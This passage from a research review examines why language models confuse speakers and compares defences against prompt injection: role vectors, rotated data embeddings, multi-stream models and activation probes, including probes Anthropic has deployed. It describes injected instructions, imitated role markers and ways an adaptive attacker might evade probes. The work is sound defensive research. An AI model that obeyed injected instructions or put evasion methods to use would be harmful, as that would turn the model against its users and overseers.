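Showing that the model relies on the record also takes two tests. Changing the record should change both whom the model names as the speaker and whether it obeys, by more than a random change of the same size. Removing the record should impair tasks that depend on the speaker and leave other tasks alone. A common way to remove a direction $w$ of length one is to subtract the activation's component along it:

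$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\, w .$$

*Refit the Probe* (2026) found that removing a probe's direction lowered accuracy more than removing any of 200 comparable random directions, but the activations still held the information elsewhere. Removing one direction therefore doesn't test whether a model needs the information, since a model that still behaves normally might be using another copy. Researchers need to train a new probe after each removal to check that nothing readable remains.

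A model could have an accurate record of who is speaking and still not use it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* describes a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B received an injection and a probe detected it. In 47 percent of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

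## Attempts to give models a dependable record of the speaker

A role marker appears only at the edges of a message, which may be thousands of tokens long. In between, each word has the same input vector whether it came from a user or a web page. The serving software has access to the source of every token, so it could give the model this information directly instead of having the model infer it.

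Each attempt tests a different explanation for role confusion. If role markers are too sparse, labelling every token should help. If the problem is that all speakers share one sequence, giving each speaker a separate sequence should help. But if models already receive enough information and rely on the wrong cues, a better signal will help little until they are trained to use it.

### A role vector on every token

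Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, chose the first approach. (They are not the group that analysed position bias.) They argue that the signal from a few markers is likely to fade over a long text, so they add a learned role vector to every token:

$$x_m = E[t_m] + S[h_m].$$

Here $E[t_m]$ is the usual vector for token $t_m$, and $S[h_m]$ is one of four vectors, one each for system text, user text, outside data and the model's own output. The software sets the label $h_m$, so nobody can forge it by typing. BERT used similar vectors to tell two passages apart. Nina Panickssery and Christopher Ackerman proposed role vectors for chat models in January 2025, including a variant that adds them at several layers.

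To test the idea, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, none containing an attack. Some versions used plain-text labels to separate the instruction from the data, and others used reserved tokens. The researchers then hid an unauthorised instruction in the data of 208 tasks, in 17 ways. The table shows how often each version resisted.

| Labels between instruction and data | Role vectors | All 17 attacks | Imitation of the text labels |
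|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | no | 24.8% | 4.8% |
| Plain text | yes | 24.5% | 5.3% |
| Reserved tokens | no | 24.8% | 7.2% |
| Reserved tokens | yes | 51.0% | 40.4% |

Neither role vectors nor reserved tokens had any effect alone, but the combination helped. This is a problem for the simplest version of the diagnosis, because every token in the second row had a role vector and the model still didn't improve. Perhaps the model could already find its instruction from the plain-text labels, so training put no pressure on it to learn what the vectors meant. Wu and colleagues recommend using role vectors and reserved tokens together but don't explain why neither works alone.

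When the training data included attacks, models with only reserved tokens resisted more than 99 percent of them. Role vectors still helped against attacks placed at both the beginning and the end of the data, an arrangement absent from training. They raised average resistance to four such attacks from 83 to 90 percent.

Using role vectors with reserved tokens, rather than reserved tokens alone, reduced Llama-2-13B's general ability only slightly. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the quality of answers, fell from 72.7 to 72.1 percent.

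Another test shows how much a model relies on the vectors. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with role vectors, then assigned the user's vector to outside data at test time. The table shows the model's resistance to a simple injected instruction.

| Training data | No role vectors | Correct vectors | User's vector on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 64% | 82% | 76% |
| Also examples with system prompts | 62% | 78% | 72% |
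| Also conflicts between roles | 84% | 87% | 77% |

In the first row, the wrong vector removed only a third of the improvement, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the data having its own label, although the system text still had a different vector from everything else. The wrong vector did the most damage after training on conflicts between roles, which suggests that this training made the model rely more on the vector. But with 208 test cases, the difference between a drop of 6 points and one of 10 is only about nine cases.

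### Rotating the vectors of data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, also change the input vector of every data token, but by rotating it. Their method takes the numbers in the vector two at a time and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

$$(a, b) \;\mapsto\; (-b, a).$$

For example, the pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotated vector has the same length as the original and is perpendicular to it. The method adds no trainable parameters.

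A rotation is harder for a layer to remove than an added vector. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$. Adding a role vector $s$ to the input gives $Wx + Ws$, so if $Ws$ is zero, the layer treats data exactly like instructions. Applying a rotation $R$ instead gives $WRx$, which equals $Wx$ for every input only if $W(R - I)$ is zero, where $I$ is the identity matrix. When the angle is 90 degrees, $R - I$ has an inverse, so $W$ itself would have to be zero, and the layer would discard its whole input. Several layers together could still learn to undo much of the difference between rotated and unrotated vectors.

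Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, again on ordinary instructions. The input to their standard models already had reserved tokens around the instruction and the data, plus a sentence explaining which was which. The main test places an unrelated instruction in one of the two parts. A model gets a high separation score if it carries out that instruction when it appears in the instruction part but not when it appears in the data. The table gives results for four of the models.

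| Model | Separation: standard | Separation: role vector | Separation: rotation | AlpacaEval: standard | AlpacaEval: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 78.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 81.3 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 | 85.3 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 | 76.3 | 76.1 |

Rotation improved separation in all six models, usually with little loss of general ability. Mistral-7B was an exception on one measure, as the share of test instructions it carried out fell from 45 to 25 percent while its separation score rose by 44 points.

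Rotation also made the models harder to attack. Averaged over the six models, the success rate of injections hidden in emails, web pages and similar text fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent. On the benchmark that Wu and colleagues used, it fell from 45.6 to 28.1 percent. The success rate of direct attacks by a user changed less, falling about 9 points on TensorTrust and Gandalf and staying the same on a test of simple rules.

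Role vectors gave no consistent benefit in Zverev and colleagues' experiments. For Llama-2-13B with reserved tokens, average resistance to four attacks was 55 percent without role vectors and 56 percent with them. Wu and colleagues had found an increase from 51 to 66 percent. The two groups used different versions of the training data and different prompt formats, so the benefit of role vectors may depend on such details.

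#### What the rotation does inside the model

The researchers trained linear probes to tell instruction tokens from data tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. In half the examples, they replaced the data with another instruction, so that wording alone would not reveal which part a token belonged to. In the standard model, the probes could reliably separate the two kinds of token only after several layers. With a role vector, probe accuracy was perfect at the input but fell to about the standard model's level in later layers. With rotation, it was perfect at the input and remained the highest of the three in later layers.

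The standard model therefore also develops a readable record of which text is data, yet it follows injected instructions more often than the rotated model. Zverev and colleagues showed that the rotated model uses its record by giving the injected instruction unrotated vectors and changing nothing else. The model then followed the instruction almost twice as often. This is stronger evidence than most of the steering experiments could provide, because only the label changed. However, the researchers measured whether the model followed the instruction and did not ask it who had written the instruction.

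The method so far covers only two categories, instructions and data, in single exchanges. An agent would need at least one more transformation to distinguish a developer's instructions from a user's.

### A separate stream for each speaker

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, remove the single sequence altogether. (This is not the group that surveyed attention sinks.) Each role has its own stream of tokens, and all the streams advance together. At every step, the model reads one token from each input stream and writes one token, or a blank, in each output stream. With $H$ streams, the probability of the whole conversation is

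$$p = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \prod_{t} p\!\left(y_t^{(h)} \,\middle|\, y_{<t}^{(1)}, \ldots, y_{<t}^{(H)}\right),$$

where $y_t^{(h)}$ is the token in stream $h$ at step $t$. Each token depends on everything that any stream contained at earlier steps. The model can therefore start answering while the user is still typing, which was the main reason for the design. It also needs no markers between messages, so an imitation of a marker has nothing to imitate.

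Su and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained Qwen models on ordinary instructions, once with separate streams for the system, the user and the assistant, and once with the same text in a single stream. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, one stream | Qwen2.5-7B, separate | Qwen3-4B, one stream | Qwen3-4B, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust | 76 | 55 | 75 | 47 |
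| Gandalf | 98 | 96 | 99 | 96 |
| Instruction hidden in data | 76 | 42 | 81 | 42 |

The two instruction-following scores changed by less than a point for Qwen2.5-7B and rose by 8 and 10 points for Qwen3-4B. In separate tests of mathematics, logic and reading with small Qwen3 models, accuracy was at most about 1 point lower than with single-stream training, and sometimes higher. The researchers also trained a 27-billion-parameter model with ten streams, but their purpose was to study how easily people can monitor its reasoning, not to test its resistance to attacks.

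These gains may not come from the separate streams alone. The design also adds a learned vector to each token to mark its stream, as Wu and colleagues do for roles, and numbers the positions in each stream from zero. Either change could help a model tell speakers apart. An experiment that added the same vectors to a single stream would show how much the separation contributes.

The comparison model also seems unusually weak. Zverev and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on similar data in an ordinary single stream, with reserved tokens and an explanation of the two parts. Only 57 percent of TensorTrust attacks succeeded against it, compared with 55 percent against the model with separate streams. The two sets of experiments differ, but careful use of markers might provide some of the benefit that Su and colleagues attribute to separate streams.

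These security tests always put the attack in the user stream, so they don't show whether a model with separate streams can tell a user's text from a tool's, which is the distinction an agent needs most.

### Were the new formats tested against imitated markers?

Edelman and colleagues point out that the papers on role vectors, separate streams, and Wang and colleagues' position gaps report better resistance to prompt injection but did not test imitations of reserved tokens. These imitations matter because they deceived models that had learned to resist misleading content.

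Two of the papers included something similar. As the first table shows, Wu and colleagues tested imitations of plain-text labels, and combining role vectors with reserved tokens raised resistance to them from 7 to 40 percent. The model still followed the injected text more than half the time, even though every token of that text had the data vector.

Zverev and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on their rotated models, with mixed results. When the attack text came at the end of the data, rotation raised Qwen2.5-7B's resistance from almost zero to about 55 percent. When it came at both ends, rotation barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's resistance, from 15 to 16 percent, and lowered Mistral-7B's from 98 to 76 percent.

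These models often followed the imitation even though every token carried a correct, unforgeable label. A sparse signal therefore can't fully explain role confusion, at least after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data. In that data, the role vector nearly always agrees with the markers and the style, so training doesn't force a model to rely on the vector or on reserved tokens.

### Comparing the model's reading with the true source

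The serving software can also use its record of where each piece of text came from to check the model for errors. If a probe classifies part of a message as user text but the record shows that it came from a tool, the model has probably confused the two. Most hidden errors in a language model are harder to catch because no one has the correct answer to compare with.

Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent each piece of text. But an injected instruction could tell the model what to answer, and asking the extra questions about every message would take a lot of computation. They then trained linear probes, on data that contained no attacks, to predict from each token's activations whether the token was part of a tool's output.

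The best probes were trained on conversations in which every message consisted of random tokens. Random tokens have no style, so they serve the same purpose as the neutral web text that Ye and colleagues used. Those earlier probes were trained on one message at a time, but in a whole conversation the speaker keeps changing, so the probe has to identify the part of the activations that changes with the speaker.

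Text that imitates a user moves the model's activations in the same direction as a real user marker, so the probe classifies it as "user". The detector exploits this mistake by comparing the probe's result with the software's record, which lists the text as "tool". The probes separated clean conversations from successful impersonations almost perfectly, including attacks where the model had answered incorrectly about the text's source.

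Edelman and colleagues compared their probe with three others:

- a role probe trained on single messages, as Ye and colleagues had done, for which they picked the best of more than 100 configurations
- a probe trained to recognise attacks with misleading content
- a probe trained to recognise both misleading content and imitation markers

The probes were compared by how many attacks each caught while wrongly flagging no more than 1 percent of clean examples. The probe trained on random conversations did best, even though some of the others were trained on attacks much like those in the test. The probe trained only on misleading content did worse than the one also trained on imitation markers, which fits the limited transfer found in adversarial training.

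An agent that reads many documents needs a detector with a low rate of false alarms. If one tool result in 10,000 contains an attack, a detector that catches every attack but flags 1 percent of harmless results raises about 100 false alarms for each real one. Emails and customer-service transcripts may be especially likely to cause false alarms because they contain genuine requests from people, and user text inside tool markers still read mostly as user text in the four-model test by Ye and colleagues.

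The comparison counted only attacks that imitated a role and had made the model carry out the unauthorised task at least once in eight attempts. This is sensible for a detector of role confusion, but it excludes other prompt injections. If a model correctly recognises a command as tool output and obeys it anyway, the probe's reading matches the role assigned by the software, so the probe doesn't flag the attack. An attacker who could repeatedly test text against the probe might also find wording that influences the model without changing the probe's reading, which makes held-out attacks an easier test than an attacker who adapts to the detector.

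### Probes in Anthropic's products

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes probes already in use that check what a tool returns before the model uses it and flag anything resembling an injected command. Edelman and colleagues identify them as linear probes. Going by this description, they detect suspected attacks and don't compare a perceived role with the true one, so they are closer to the rival probes in the experiment above. They could catch an injected command that doesn't imitate anyone.

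Anthropic tested the probes against an automated attacker that had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks and 14 tasks that involve operating a computer. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning.

| Model | Coding, no probes | Coding, probes | Computer use, no probes | Computer use, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03 | 2.09 | 7.14 | 5.11 |
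| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

The probes cut successful attacks on the two Opus models by about 70 percent in coding but helped less reliably elsewhere. The success rate against Mythos 5 in coding hardly changed, and the number of tasks with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11. Because the attacker has many attempts, it can compromise a task even with a small success rate. With probes on, it succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in 4 of the 40 coding tasks.

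For tasks in a web browser, Anthropic tested the probes together with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With both in place, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 environments, whereas 3.7 percent of attempts succeeded without safeguards. The result doesn't show how much the probes contributed, but it illustrates the advantage of checking both the model's input and its attempted actions, since an attack has to get past both checks.

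A model can resist harmful injections by recognising them as attacks, without knowing who sent them. The low rates for Opus 5 without probes are therefore consistent with the finding of Edelman and colleagues that it obeyed forged and real requests about equally often.

### Correcting the model or catching its mistakes

Detection can work even while the model remains confused. Developers can add a probe to an existing model without changing its behaviour in ordinary use, and Edelman and colleagues report that theirs adds very little computation. But a probe only flags text. The software then has to block the text, ask the user or let the agent continue, and blocking may remove a document the agent needs for its task. Running a probe also requires access to the model's activations, so a company that uses a model through an online service depends on the provider.

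Changing the input format could remove the confusion about who is speaking and help with mistakes that involve no attacker, such as when Claude acted on a command it had written itself. But the new signal is useful only if the model learns to rely on it. The best evidence that a model can do this comes from the rotated vectors, since removing the rotation from an injected instruction nearly doubled how often the model obeyed it. Role vectors helped a lot in one group's experiments and hardly at all in another's, and the choice of markers and training data seems to matter as much as the vectors.

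Both routes are also limited because the software tracks which speaker produced each token, but not where the idea behind it came from. If a model copies a command from a web page into its own reasoning, the copied words are correctly labelled as the model's own. Even a model that identifies every speaker correctly could then treat the command as its own conclusion and obey it, and a probe that compares roles would find no mismatch.

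The obvious next experiment is to train a model with role vectors or rotation on conversations where the label conflicts with both the style of the text and imitation markers, so that only the label leads to the right reply. The tests should use long conversations where users and tools alternate, with kinds of imitation absent from training. If the model still confused speakers, its role probe would show whether the label had been lost or was still readable but unused.
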